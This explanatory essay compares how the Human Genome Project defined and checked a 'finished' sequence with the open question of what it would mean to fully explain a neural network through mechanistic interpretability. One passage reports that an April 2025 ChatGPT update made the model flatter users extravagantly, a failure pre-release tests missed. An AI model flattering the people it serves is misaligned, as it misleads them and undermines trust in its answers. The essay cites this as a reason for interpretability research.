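# Why the Human Genome Could Be Declared Finished, and Whether a Neural Network Could Be Declared Explained

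## What was the Human Genome Project, and why is it compared with interpretability?

The Human Genome Project was an international research programme that worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. It began in 1990, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field, in which researchers try to explain how artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, arrive at their outputs. Some people in and around the field compare it to the genome project because both study an enormous object that no engineer designed. Evolution produced the genome, and automated training produces neural networks. In both cases, people hope that a full description will let them repair what goes wrong. The geneticists could say when they had finished, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on how to tell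 when they have, though the head of one company has already named a year for finishing.

### DNA and the reference genome

DNA is a long chain molecule. Each link carries one of four bases, adenine, cytosine, guanine or thymine (abbreviated A, C, G and T), so a stretch of DNA can be written as a string of letters such as GATTACA. The molecule has two strands, and because A always pairs with T and C with G, the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. Cells package DNA in chromosomes, each of which holds one continuous molecule. Humans have 24 kinds of chromosome, numbered 1 to 22 plus X and Y. The genome is one copy of the whole sequence, about 3 billion letters long.

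No machine of the 1990s could read a chromosome from end to end. Sequencing machines returned stretches of several hundred letters, called reads. To recover the longer text, geneticists broke many copies of the DNA at different places, read the fragments and joined the reads where they overlapped. "Assembly" means both this process and the resulting text. If one read is ACGTTAG and another is TTAGCCA, a computer can use the shared TTAG to join them as ACGTTAGCCA. This join is reliable only if the overlap is distinctive. If TTAG also occurs in a thousand other places, the second read could belong at any of them. Real overlaps are much longer than four letters, but human DNA also contains repeats longer than a read.

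Those repeats cluster in heterochromatin, the compact part of the chromosomes. Much of it lies around the centromere, the region by which a dividing cell pulls a chromosome to one side. The project left heterochromatin out and targeted euchromatin, the looser, gene-rich part.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) says in *2003: Human Genome Project Completed* that the project's primary goal was to produce a reference sequence, a standard text with which researchers can compare any person's DNA. The sequence draws on several donors, so it is not any one person's genome. It works like a coordinate system. A clinician can report that a patient has a T at a numbered position on chromosome 7 where the reference has a C, and a colleague elsewhere can look up the same position.

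The project's first five-year plan covered 1990 to 1995, and about 18 countries eventually took part. The consortium had a rough draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule, according to the US Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. It announced completion in April 2003, having finished 99% of the gene-containing part of the sequence, more than its goal of 95%. It published its paper on the finished sequence in October 2004. In 2022 a different group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, published a human assembly without gaps.

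### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple operations. In a language model, strings of numbers represent words, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains. A network's basic unit is the artificial neuron, which in its simplest form multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, if a neuron has the weights 2 and −4, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, so it passes on 2. The inputs 1 and 1 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it passes on 0.

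The weights, here 2 and −4, stay the same whatever the input. Training sets them through many small automatic adjustments that bring the network's outputs closer to what its trainers want. The results, 2 in one case and 0 in the other, are activations, the numbers that the network computes for a particular input. R1, a large language model that researchers at the start-up Goodfire have studied, has 671 billion weights.

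Anyone with the model's files can inspect every weight and record every activation. But a printout of 671 billion numbers explains very little, so researchers look for larger, meaningful units. A feature is a property of the input or task that they think the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives the toy example of a three-neuron model in which thoughts of cats might produce average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The arrow from zero to that point is the direction for "cat". Axios's *Researchers shed light on AI's "black box"* (2024) reports that in 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, identified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, close to features for Alcatraz Island and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. Amplifying or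 suppressing such features changed Claude's responses.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, though early researchers hoped each would stand for just one. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. To separate these combinations, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of candidate features.

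A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. In the standard example, an image network's detectors for car windows, car bodies and wheels feed a detector for whole cars. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network's activity to see what depends on it. If the car detector responds just as strongly with the wheel detector silenced, the wheel detector matters less to the mechanism than the proposed circuit implied.

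Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain what a network does in terms of these internal computations. Quanta Magazine contrasts it with research that observes how models respond to different prompts, much as a behavioural psychologist would. The practical reason to look inside a model is that outside testing can miss failures. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, opens his essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) with the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly, a problem that OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal. Researchers disagree about how much they need to explain to catch such failures. Some want to explain the entire mechanism, while others would settle for whatever partial knowledge solves a given problem.

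### Who draws the comparison

Investors and entrepreneurs have drawn the parallel most clearly. In July 2025, Roelof Botha and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital interviewed Ho for a podcast episode, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Ho compared present-day training to letting a tree grow wild, and said he wanted it to become more like growing a bonsai. Botha, who mentioned his own work in genetics, said this sounded like the Human Genome Project. He said people had needed to read DNA and understand the building blocks of life, and were now starting to edit it with CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at a chosen place, to cure diseases and protect crops. Ho agreed and said his company often thinks about the analogy. The company also works on DNA directly with the Arc Institute, whose model Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a genetic sequence.

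The two men took an order of work from the genome project: read, understand, edit. Neither mentioned the project's error standard or its definition of "finished". Their version also conflates reading the genome with understanding what it does, which genetics has had to keep separate. The project read the genome, but more than two decades later, Bloomberg Opinion's *Even Tech Skeptics Can Cheer AI's Promise in Decoding the Dark Genome* called sequencing cheap and easy while describing much of what the genome does as a mystery.

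Near the start of the conversation, Huang asked how far anyone could hope to understand a large language model. Ho thought it "very, very possible", because researchers have full access to a network's neurons and weights, while neuroscientists struggle to get any signal from a single brain cell. He said that researchers could already explain "some percentage of the network" by reconstructing it and extracting its concepts, and that they could now raise that figure step by step. Botha wondered whether this was a labour of Sisyphus, given that models keep growing. Ho conceded that in some ways it was, but said that language models now label the features researchers extract, so better models also mean better tools.

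Huang's last question was whether researchers would ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a network, and if so in what year. Ho said the answer might not come in the form of features and circuits, and might need a new conception of a model's units of computation. He then said, "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out." His caveat about units is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark about percentages, because if today's units turn out to be the wrong ones, a score in those units does not measure how close researchers are to finishing.

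Ho has a commercial interest in optimism. Goodfire develops an interpretability platform, Ember, in partnership with customers, and SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Menlo Ventures and Anthropic among its April 2025 backers. Sequoia, which invests in young companies, is not on the list, though Huang joked that 2028 would arrive just in time for Ho's next funding round. Ho's essay is more guarded than his podcast remarks. It gives no date and concedes that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit".

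Other researchers tend to use different comparisons. The closest to Botha's is in an essay explaining a decision to leave the field. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* says that using mechanistic interpretability to make AI safe is like trying to cure diseases by understanding every single gene in the human genome. The author grants that this is very powerful when it works, but complains that researchers grow attached to a method and lose sight of the question it was supposed to answer. This is an objection to the strategy, and it leaves open whether the catalogue could ever be complete.

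Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, believe that people can fully interpret artificial networks, with effort comparable to that of interpreting biological ones. They note that artificial networks are convenient to study because experiments are quick, any intervention is possible and measurements are exact. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, since nobody has fully interpreted a human brain or can say how much effort it would take.

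Other comparisons are similarly open-ended. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic, who calls the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. *Neural networks and the human body*, by the researcher tdooms, compares it with the history of medicine, though tdooms admits to knowing nothing about medicine. Chris Olah, whom many regard as the field's founder, compared it with software in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He said that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but that "very hard" need not mean impossible. But *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes him as saying that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark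 matter". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

### What would "all" mean for a model?

Ho's prediction depends on how "all" is interpreted, and the counts published so far differ widely. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and released the results in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. This could count as explaining them all, although OpenAI described the explanations as imperfect. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI at the time, had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

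Cammarata has since moved to Goodfire, and in October 2026 he published much higher figures. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" do, with only 2–4% not yet understood. A pole is roughly one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron's value can move. He also now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped outlines, which a cat's face and the front of a car share.

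If that reading holds up, individual neurons are more legible than most of the field had assumed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The model, the unit and the tools all changed between them. In a reply reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda says he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also worries that even if every neuron had one meaning, a list of those meanings would not reveal how neurons act in combination. In the Hindustan Times article's example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something sinister only when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

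Counting features instead runs into a problem sooner, because nobody knows how many there are. Anthropic's researchers found millions in 2024 and believed these were a fraction of the features in the model. They had no estimate of the full number and did not know "how we'd know we got all of them (if that's even the right frame!)". *God Help Us* adds that different teams mapping the same model got different results. The weights are easy to count, and researchers can inspect every one as soon as training ends, but no one considers that an explanation. What, then, would researchers have to account for before they could say they had explained a whole model?

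## What made the genome a target that could be finished?

A complete human genome sequence gives the letter at every position on every chromosome. Researchers could work towards one because DNA has a finite length, which they can estimate without sequencing it, and a linear order with physical ends. Chemistry fixes its alphabet, and different methods should produce the same sequence from the same DNA. These properties let geneticists count what was missing, but the project still had to decide whose DNA to read and which parts of it to include.

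### Length, order, alphabet and a repeatable answer

Base pairs all have nearly the same mass, so biologists can estimate the length of a genome by measuring how much DNA a cell nucleus holds. One copy of the human genome weighs roughly 3.3 picograms (trillionths of a gram) and one base pair about 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ grams, which gives about 3 billion pairs. With such an estimate, biologists can calculate what fraction of the genome they have sequenced. When the public consortium published its draft in 2001, Weitzman reported in *The Human Genome Consortium paper* that the draft covered 94% of the genome's estimated length of about 3.2 billion bases.

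Researchers can also use a genome's known length to detect missing sequence in an assembly. Miga, Koren and colleagues (2020), in *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome*, assembled 2.94 billion bases from a human cell line and compared this with an expected 3.2 billion. They estimated that their software had merged about 170 million bases of nearly identical sequence. The comparison is too rough to confirm that the last few percent is present, because elsewhere in the paper they put the genome's length at 3.09 billion bases, over 100 million fewer than 3.2 billion.

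The linear order lets geneticists locate gaps. Every unread stretch lies between two known neighbours, or between one neighbour and the end of a chromosome, so researchers can list the gaps and close them one at a time. They can also divide the work. Birney explains in *The International Human Genome Project* (2021) that a map of cloned fragments allowed different groups to sequence particular chromosomes. Japanese and German laboratories worked on chromosome 21, for example, and a French group worked on chromosome 14.

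Researchers can recognise the end of a chromosome because it is capped by a telomere, in which the letters TTAGGG repeat for thousands of bases. A set of 23 chromosomes has 46 telomeres. Miga and colleagues found 41 at the ends of their assembled pieces, so they knew that at least five ends were still missing. Once a chromosome's sequence runs without a break from one telomere to the other, it cannot be extended any further.

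Errors in a genome sequence can be counted because each position holds A, C, G or T, so a proposed letter is either right or wrong. The project could therefore express its accuracy standard as a number of errors per 10,000 bases. Geneticists did not have to choose these units, whereas interpretability researchers still have to choose theirs. The four letters do leave out some chemistry. Cells attach small tags called methyl groups to some of the Cs, and Miga and colleagues mapped these tags along the X chromosome, but the reference sequence shows a C whether or not it is tagged.

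Finally, the sequence of a DNA molecule does not depend on the method used to read it. If two methods give different sequences for the same molecule, at least one is wrong. Geneticists can therefore check an assembly against measurements that involve no sequencing. The centromere of the X chromosome consists largely of repeats of a single 2,057-base unit, and Miga and colleagues assembled an array of these units about 3.1 million bases long. They also cut the same DNA with an enzyme and estimated the array's length from how far the fragments travelled through a gel, which gave 2.8 to 3.1 million bases. A chemical count found about 1,408 units, or 2.9 million bases. The three figures agree to within about a tenth, which supports the overall size of the array, but these measurements are too coarse to reveal a few wrong letters or missing copies.

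The two drafts of 2001, the best-known pair of human sequences, are a weaker example of independent agreement because they matched partly because they shared data. The public consortium mapped large cloned pieces before sequencing them, whereas the company Celera Genomics sequenced random fragments of the whole genome. The Scientist's *The Celera paper* reports that Celera used DNA from five donors, in reads averaging 543 bases, and reached more than eightfold depth. But Celera produced only 14.8 billion bases itself, about five times the length of its 2.91-billion-base sequence. The rest came from the consortium's public data, which Celera cut by computer into 550-base fragments.

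### How many reads does a genome need?

Because a genome has a finite length, researchers can also calculate how much sequencing it should take. The National Research Council's *Calculating the Secrets of Life* (1995) describes two mathematical problems in mapping a genome from random pieces, which are how to order the pieces and how many are needed to cover virtually all of the genome. Eric Lander and Michael Waterman had published the standard answer to the second problem in 1988. They developed their model for mapping cloned fragments, but it works equally well for sequencing reads.

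Suppose that N reads, each L bases long, start at random and independent places on a genome of G bases. The reads contain NL bases in total, so the average number of reads over any one base, the depth, is

c = NL / G

Now pick one base. A read covers it only if the read starts at that base or at one of the L − 1 positions before it. Ignoring the ends of chromosomes, the chance of this is L/G, and the chance that a given read misses the base is 1 − L/G. All N reads miss it with probability

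(1 − L/G)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᶜ

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is very good when N is large and L is a tiny part of G. *Sequence Composition and Gene Content of the Short Arm of Rye* applies it to estimate the chance that a sequencing project missed a particular gene. Across the whole genome, the expected number of uncovered bases is Ge⁻ᶜ.

Similar reasoning gives the number of gaps. A gap follows a read if no other read starts within it. On average, c reads start in any stretch of L positions, so the chance that none does is again e⁻ᶜ. Each of the N reads has this chance of being the last one before a gap, so the expected number of gaps is about Ne⁻ᶜ.

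Sequencing a genome of 3 billion bases to a depth of 8 with 500-base reads takes 48 million reads. The expected fraction left uncovered is e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, which leaves roughly 1 million bases in about 16,000 gaps averaging some 60 bases each. The sequence is nearly complete but broken into thousands of pieces, and the percentage of bases covered gives little idea of how fragmented it is.

| Read length (bases) | Depth | Reads | Expected uncovered bases | Expected gaps |
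|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 8 | 48 million | 1 million | 16,000 |
| 500 | 19 | 114 million | 17 | 0.6 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 4.5 million | 0.0003 | 0.0000004 |

The last row uses reads of 20,000 bases, which sequencing machines could produce accurately by the time of the 2022 assembly. At thirtyfold depth, the model predicts about one gap in every two million such projects.

These figures count two reads as joined even if they barely touch. In practice, a computer can join two reads only if they overlap by some minimum length. If that minimum is a tenth of the read length, the next read has to start within the first nine-tenths of the one before, and the expected number of gaps becomes Ne⁻⁰·⁹ᶜ. In the first example, this raises the expected number from 16,000 to about 36,000. The reads still cover the same bases, but some neighbouring reads overlap too little to be joined.

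All of this depends on knowing G. *Bioinformatics for Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing of Microbial Communities* describes a case where G is unknown, the combined DNA of all the microbes in a soil sample. Its size has to be inferred from how often random reads land on the same place. In about 100 million bases of reads, only some 300,000 positions came up exactly twice. If every species is equally common, this implies a combined length of 16.7 billion bases, and researchers would need to sequence 133 billion bases to cover the most abundant genome eight times. If one dominant species accounts for all the overlaps, and each genome is 6 million bases long, about 2 billion more bases would be enough to assemble that species' genome. Estimates of the sequencing needed therefore differ more than sixtyfold on the same data, depending on how common each species is assumed to be. The human genome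 project's estimates of total length differed by only a few percent.

### Why more reads could not finish the job

The model predicts that 500-base reads at nineteenfold depth would leave less than one gap in the human genome. No such project could have finished the genome, because reads can cover a genome without being enough to reconstruct it, and real reads do not start at random places. The formula itself is not the problem, since *Generalized Gap Model for Bacterial Artificial Chromosome Clone Fingerprint Mapping* (2002) examined claims that the theory becomes inconsistent at high depth and found them incorrect.

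Geneticists recognized early that reconstructing a genome from short pieces would be difficult. A 1995 National Research Council chapter described random sequencing of short pieces as effective only for genomes under 100,000 bases, partly because repeated sequences made overlaps harder to recognize.

A small example shows why more pieces do not help. Here are two different sequences, with spaces added around a repeat, TTAG:

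```
CA TTAG CC TTAG GG TTAG AC
CA TTAG GG TTAG CC TTAG AC
```

The segments CC and GG have changed places. Suppose a machine returns perfect five-letter reads. Both sequences produce the same 16 distinct reads, including CATTA, ATTAG and TTAGC, so even a million copies of each read would give no evidence for one order over the other. A six-letter read can distinguish the sequences because it can include the whole repeat and one letter on either side. ATTAGC occurs only in the first sequence and ATTAGG only in the second.

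Bresler, Bresler and Tse (2013), in *Optimal assembly for high throughput shotgun sequencing*, state the general condition for ambiguity. Two copies of one repeat don't cause it by themselves, because the single segment between them has nothing to swap with. Ambiguity arises from three copies, as in the example, or from two repeats that alternate along the chromosome, R...S...R...S, where the segments between each R and the following S can change places. If no read spans the copies in such a pattern, another sequence of the same length fits the reads equally well.

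Read length therefore has a threshold below which reconstruction is impossible at any depth. For many genomes, reads only slightly longer than the threshold need little more depth than the Lander-Waterman model requires. Bresler and colleagues calculated this threshold for human chromosome 19. Its longest repeat was 4,092 bases, but the longest alternating pair, which set the threshold, was only 2,248. A simple program that always joins the two reads with the largest overlap needs reads that span the longest repeat, while a better program can use reads not much longer than 2,248 bases. The calculation assumes reads without errors. It also uses the sequence of chromosome 19 available at the time. Geneticists had not yet finished any human chromosome from end to end, so the true threshold was probably much higher.

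Tests on real data show that reads can cover a genome and still not be enough to assemble it completely. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a genome of only 4.6 million bases, and the Lander-Waterman model predicts that 36-base reads at about fiftyfold depth should cover it completely. *Read Length and Repeat Resolution* assembled error-free 36-base reads and found many more gaps than the model predicted. For the human genome, Miga and colleagues used very long reads at thirtyfold depth, with half the long-read data in reads of at least 70,000 bases, and a smaller set of reads of another type. The model predicts essentially no gaps for such data, but after corrections the assembly was still in 448 pieces, where a complete one would have had 23.

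On the X chromosome, the initial assembly broke at the centromere and at two duplicated segments longer than 100,000 bases. The team resolved the duplicated segments using individual reads that extended through them into distinctive sequence on both sides. No read could span the centromere's repeat array, which was 3.1 million bases long, because the longest validated read was only 1.04 million, so the team used slight differences between copies of the repeating unit as markers. Researchers can therefore resolve a repeat with reads that are long enough to span it or accurate enough to distinguish its copies, though only spanning works if the copies are identical.

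Long runs of one repeated unit also make it hard to tell how many copies there are. A read that lies entirely inside the run fits ten copies as well as eleven. The number of reads offers a clue, because if software merges two copies into one, about twice as many reads match the merged copy. But that number does not show which differences belong to which copy. Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond the Human Genome Project* that when people's DNA is compared with a reference containing a merged copy, the small differences between the original copies look like genetic variants, and everyone appears to have inherited two versions of the same position.

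The other unrealistic assumption was that reads start at random places in the genome. The project copied human DNA by inserting fragments into bacteria and letting the bacteria multiply. The main tool, the bacterial artificial chromosome, stably held around 250,000 bases of human DNA, according to Birney. Some human sequences do not survive well in bacteria, so they produce few reads or none. Suppose that this happens to 1% of a 3-billion-base genome. At a depth of 8, chance leaves about 1 million bases uncovered, while failed cloning leaves 30 million. Raising the depth to 30 removes the first loss but not the second. To recover the 30 million bases, researchers need a different way to copy or read the DNA.

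### Whose genome, and how much of it?

People's genomes differ, and each person inherits two differing copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. A reference with one letter at each position has to leave some of this variation out, so even perfect reads would not have determined what "the" human genome was.

*Semi-automated assembly of high-quality diploid human reference genomes* describes GRCh38, the most widely used version of the project's reference, as combining sequence from 20 anonymous volunteers, one of whom supplied about 70% of it. Birney counts about 50 libraries (collections of cloned fragments) rather than donors. He says researchers can infer that the donor of the most heavily used library, RP11, was African-American. The reference therefore has more diverse ancestry than most people realised, although the other libraries tilt it towards recent European ancestry.

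Combining DNA from different donors complicates the idea that different methods should give the same answer. If two fragments from one copy of a chromosome disagree, there is an error, but fragments from different donors, or from one donor's two copies, can disagree and both be right. Using a single donor doesn't solve this, since that person still has two copies, so the 2022 assembly used a cell line with essentially one.

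Birney defends the use of a mosaic because humans are a young species with relatively few large rearrangements between individuals, so for much of the genome "any human" will serve as a reasonable reference. *Assembly and annotation of an Ashkenazi human reference genome* offers some support. Its assembly, Ash1, takes 98% of its sequence from one Ashkenazi individual and contains all the genes in GRCh38, with only 40 protein-coding and 54 other genes (0.22% of the total) appearing in fewer copies. This agreement is not fully independent, because the researchers used GRCh38 to arrange their assembled pieces into chromosomes and to fill in the remaining 2%. They also did not search for extra copies of genes.

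The argument works less well where people differ in more than single letters. Birney's main example is the major histocompatibility complex, a group of genes important to the immune system, where the choice of reference affects the analysis. Another example is the repeat array at the centromere of the X chromosome. Earlier studies of 49 such arrays, which Miga and colleagues cite, found lengths from 2.2 to 3.7 million bases, so the correct length depends on which X chromosome is sequenced.

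Researchers have since begun to build pangenomes, references that combine the genomes of many people. Taylor and colleagues report that a draft pangenome adds 119 million bases of variable euchromatic sequence and 1,115 gene duplications to GRCh38. A pangenome can be represented as a graph, with paths that split where people's sequences differ and rejoin where they agree. It has a less obvious stopping point than a single genome, since the next person may carry a variant that nobody has recorded. Its builders aim to capture the large majority of common variation, so they have to decide what counts as common and how much of it is enough.

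The original project also had to choose how much of its composite genome to count, and leaving out heterochromatin raised the headline figure. The sequence published in 2004 contained 2.85 billion bases, which Taylor and colleagues give as 99% of the euchromatic genome. The same sequence is about 92% of a whole genome of 3.09 billion bases.

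## What counted as finished in 2003, and who checked?

The Human Genome Project counted a sequence as finished if it had at most one error in 10,000 bases and no gaps except those that available techniques could not close. Its goal was to cover at least 95% of the euchromatin with finished sequence. The sequencing centres agreed on the error rate in 1997, and it was still the official figure in 2003. They originally had a long-term goal of no gaps, but later made an exception for the hardest ones. The centres also checked samples of each other's work, and the largest check found errors at roughly a tenth of the permitted rate.

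### Why one error in 10,000?

The figure dates from a spring 1996 workshop on validating DNA sequence, according to Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues at NHGRI in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (1999). They explained that the project needed its own quality standard because nobody would review the data in the usual way. Publicly funded laboratories were supposed to release sequence within 24 hours, into databases rather than journals, and other scientists would probably never repeat most of the work.

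How accurate a sequence needs to be depends on its use. Felsenfeld and colleagues thought rough data might be enough to identify the protein-coding parts of genes. But common single-letter differences between people occur about once in 1,000 bases, and a reference with errors that frequent would be little help in finding them. At one error in 10,000 bases, real differences outnumber errors by about ten to one. JASON (1997), a group of scientists who advise the US government, thought a quantitative understanding of the data's quality was almost as important as the sequence itself.

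The centres adopted the figure at their second strategy meeting in Bermuda, which ended on 2 March 1997. Some later accounts, such as *Establishing standard definitions for genome sequences* (2009), date it to the first meeting, in February 1996. But the summary of that meeting in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* covers data release and coordination, and gives no error rate. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) found that daily data sharing also served as quality control.

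The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, published the 1997 standards. Its *Summary of the Report of the Second International Strategy Meeting* (1997) called for an error rate of one in 10,000 or less "for most sequence". Centres were to verify each assembly with at least two restriction enzymes, which cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. The fragment lengths a computer predicted from the assembly could then be compared with those measured in a laboratory.

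The participants set a long-term goal of no gaps, although they recognised that this was not yet routine. Centres were to estimate the size of each remaining gap and state why they had not closed it. The participants also raised the idea of a database listing all the gaps in "finished" sequence (the quotation marks are HUGO's).

In 1998, Francis Collins and colleagues published the US goals for the next five years in *Science*. A summary that Oak Ridge National Laboratory adapted from their paper gives the same error rate and describes the intended sequence as "largely continuous across each human chromosome", a weaker standard than having no gaps. The laboratory also lists the goal of finishing 95% of the "gene-containing part", a common public name for the euchromatin.

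At this stage, NHGRI mostly applied the word "finished" to pieces of sequence. A piece counted if it was at least 30,000 bases long and had no gaps or ambiguous letters. Neighbouring pieces could still have gaps between them, and Felsenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that the early quality checks could not detect these.

### The Phred scale

Geneticists often express accuracy as a Phred score, after a computer program that Brent Ewing, Phil Green and colleagues described in 1998. Phred takes the signal from a sequencing machine, decides which letter it represents and estimates the probability P that this letter is wrong. The score is

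Q = −10 log₁₀(P)

so each extra 10 points means a tenfold lower probability of error. For the project's threshold, P is 1/10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Its logarithm is −4, which gives Q40. When the consortium published the finished sequence in October 2004, it estimated about one error per 100,000 bases, or Q50.

| Score | Error rate | Errors expected in 2.85 billion bases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q20 | 1 in 100 | 28.5 million |
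| Q30 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.85 million |
| Q40 (the standard) | 1 in 10,000 | 285,000 |
| Q50 (the reported rate) | 1 in 100,000 | 28,500 |

The standard therefore allowed about 285,000 errors in the sequence, while the reported rate implies about 28,500. A geneticist who compares a patient's DNA with the reference should find about 100 real differences for every error in the reference at the reported rate, and about ten at the permitted rate.

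Because the scale is logarithmic, a few weak places can account for much of the total error. Suppose that 99% of the bases in a fragment have a score of 50 and 1% have a score of 30. The average error rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002

or one in 50,000, which is Q47. Half of the expected errors lie in the weakest 1% of the fragment, so that is where extra work does the most good.

A Phred score estimates only the chance that a letter is wrong. If software joins two fragments that belong in different places, the sequence will be wrong even when every letter has a high score. The centres therefore needed other checks.

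### When could a centre stop working on a region?

The consortium agreed on detailed rules at its seventh international meeting. NHGRI's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions* (2001) gives a version of these rules, with a default statement for centres to attach to each finished clone, a fragment of human DNA that bacteria had copied. In it, the centre declared that it had read every region on both strands, read it with a second chemical method, or covered it with high-quality data (a Phred score of 30). It also declared that it had tried to resolve all problems and confirmed the assembly with a restriction enzyme. The score of 30 is lower than the project's Q40 because it applied to individual positions, whereas Q40 was an average for the whole sequence.

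If a region did not meet these conditions, the centre could still submit it with a label. For example, a clone might contain a long run of one repeated unit. The finisher (the specialist who resolved problem regions) had to connect the run to distinctive sequence on both sides and try to estimate its length. If the number of copies was still uncertain, the finisher joined the two sides, recorded the estimated size and added the label "unresolved tandem repeat". The resulting sequence had no visible break, although some copies might be missing.

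Most members of the working group preferred this to inserting a row of Ns, which stand for unknown bases. They argued that Ns would make the sequence look worse than it was, since they knew the repeated unit and lacked only the number of copies. Others wanted the Ns. The group also disagreed about gaps outside repeats. Some members argued strongly that a clone with such a gap should not count as finished, but some centres were already submitting such clones, either with Ns in the gap or with the two ends joined and a note attached.

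In difficult regions, the rules required each centre to make its "best effort", so whether a region counted as finished depended partly on how hard the centre had tried. Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues later found, in *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, that quality varied more with the centre than with any other factor they examined. Centres had set different thresholds for calling a region finished, and how strict they were about gaps depended on production pressure and staff experience as well as the difficulty of the DNA.

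### From 150,000 gaps to 341

The working draft of June 2000 covered about 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). Only 28% of the draft was in finished form, and it had about 150,000 gaps. UCSC's *Human Genome Project Working Draft Caveats* warned users that some contamination remained, including sequence from other species, and that all positions would change whenever the data changed, which kept the draft from working as a coordinate system.

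| | Draft, as published in 2001 | Finished sequence, 2004 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Euchromatin covered | about 90% | about 99% |
| Gaps | 147,821 | 341 |
| Length of unbroken stretches (N50) | 81,000 bases | 38.5 million bases |

At least half of all bases lie in unbroken stretches as long as the N50 or longer. The N50 rose about 475-fold, while coverage rose by only nine percentage points. A gene can span tens of thousands of bases, so genes often ran across breaks in the draft, and the draft's 90% coverage was a poor guide to how many genes contained errors. When the consortium mapped its 2004 catalogue of gene transcripts onto the draft, 58% of the transcripts had at least one error, and 39% had a segment missing or out of order.

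The consortium estimated that finishing took about as much time and money as producing the draft. *Assessing the Quality of Finished Genomic Sequence* explains that centres had already automated producing reads, but finishing required people to make decisions and run several rounds of experiments on each problem.

### Who checked the letters?

The sequencing centres began by checking each other. In the spring of 1997, nine groups took part in a trial in which each clone's raw data went to two other laboratories. Those laboratories tried to reassemble the sequence and counted the differences between their version and the published one. In a second round that began that September, the checkers also resequenced DNA to settle disagreements.

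Felsenfeld and colleagues report that the second round compared 36 clones. By the harsher of the two checkers' reports, 22 had fewer than one error in 10,000 bases. Three had more than one in 2,000 and contained almost half of the single-letter errors. The other 33 clones together had 120 errors in 1.59 million bases, or about one in 13,000. More than half of the single-letter errors seemed to come from people editing the sequence by hand, and the checkers could correct them from the original data. The two checkers for each clone usually agreed about its general quality but often found different errors, which suggests one check was not enough to catch them all.

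The results of the largest check appeared in May 2004. NHGRI asked Schmutz and colleagues at the Stanford Human Genome Center to examine 197 clones from seven centres, totalling 34.2 million bases. For each clone, the team sequenced new fragments to three- or fourfold depth and combined these reads with the original centre's reads. They then finished the sequence again to a higher standard and compared the result with the centre's submission.

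The checkers found no errors in 59 of the clones, and 184 met the target of fewer than one wrong base in 10,000. Of the 13 that missed it, 12 did so because of large errors, which affected at least 50 bases in a row. Most of the large errors were due to incorrect joins or deletions, often in repetitive regions.

Schmutz and colleagues found 466 errors, or about 1.4 per 100,000 bases, counting each insertion or deletion once, however many bases it affected. After adjusting for how much of the genome each centre had produced, they estimated 0.7 errors per 100,000 bases. The consortium's summary of the check gave 1.1 small errors and 0.03 large ones per 100,000. The figures differ because the groups counted and weighted errors differently, but all are far below the permitted 10 per 100,000.

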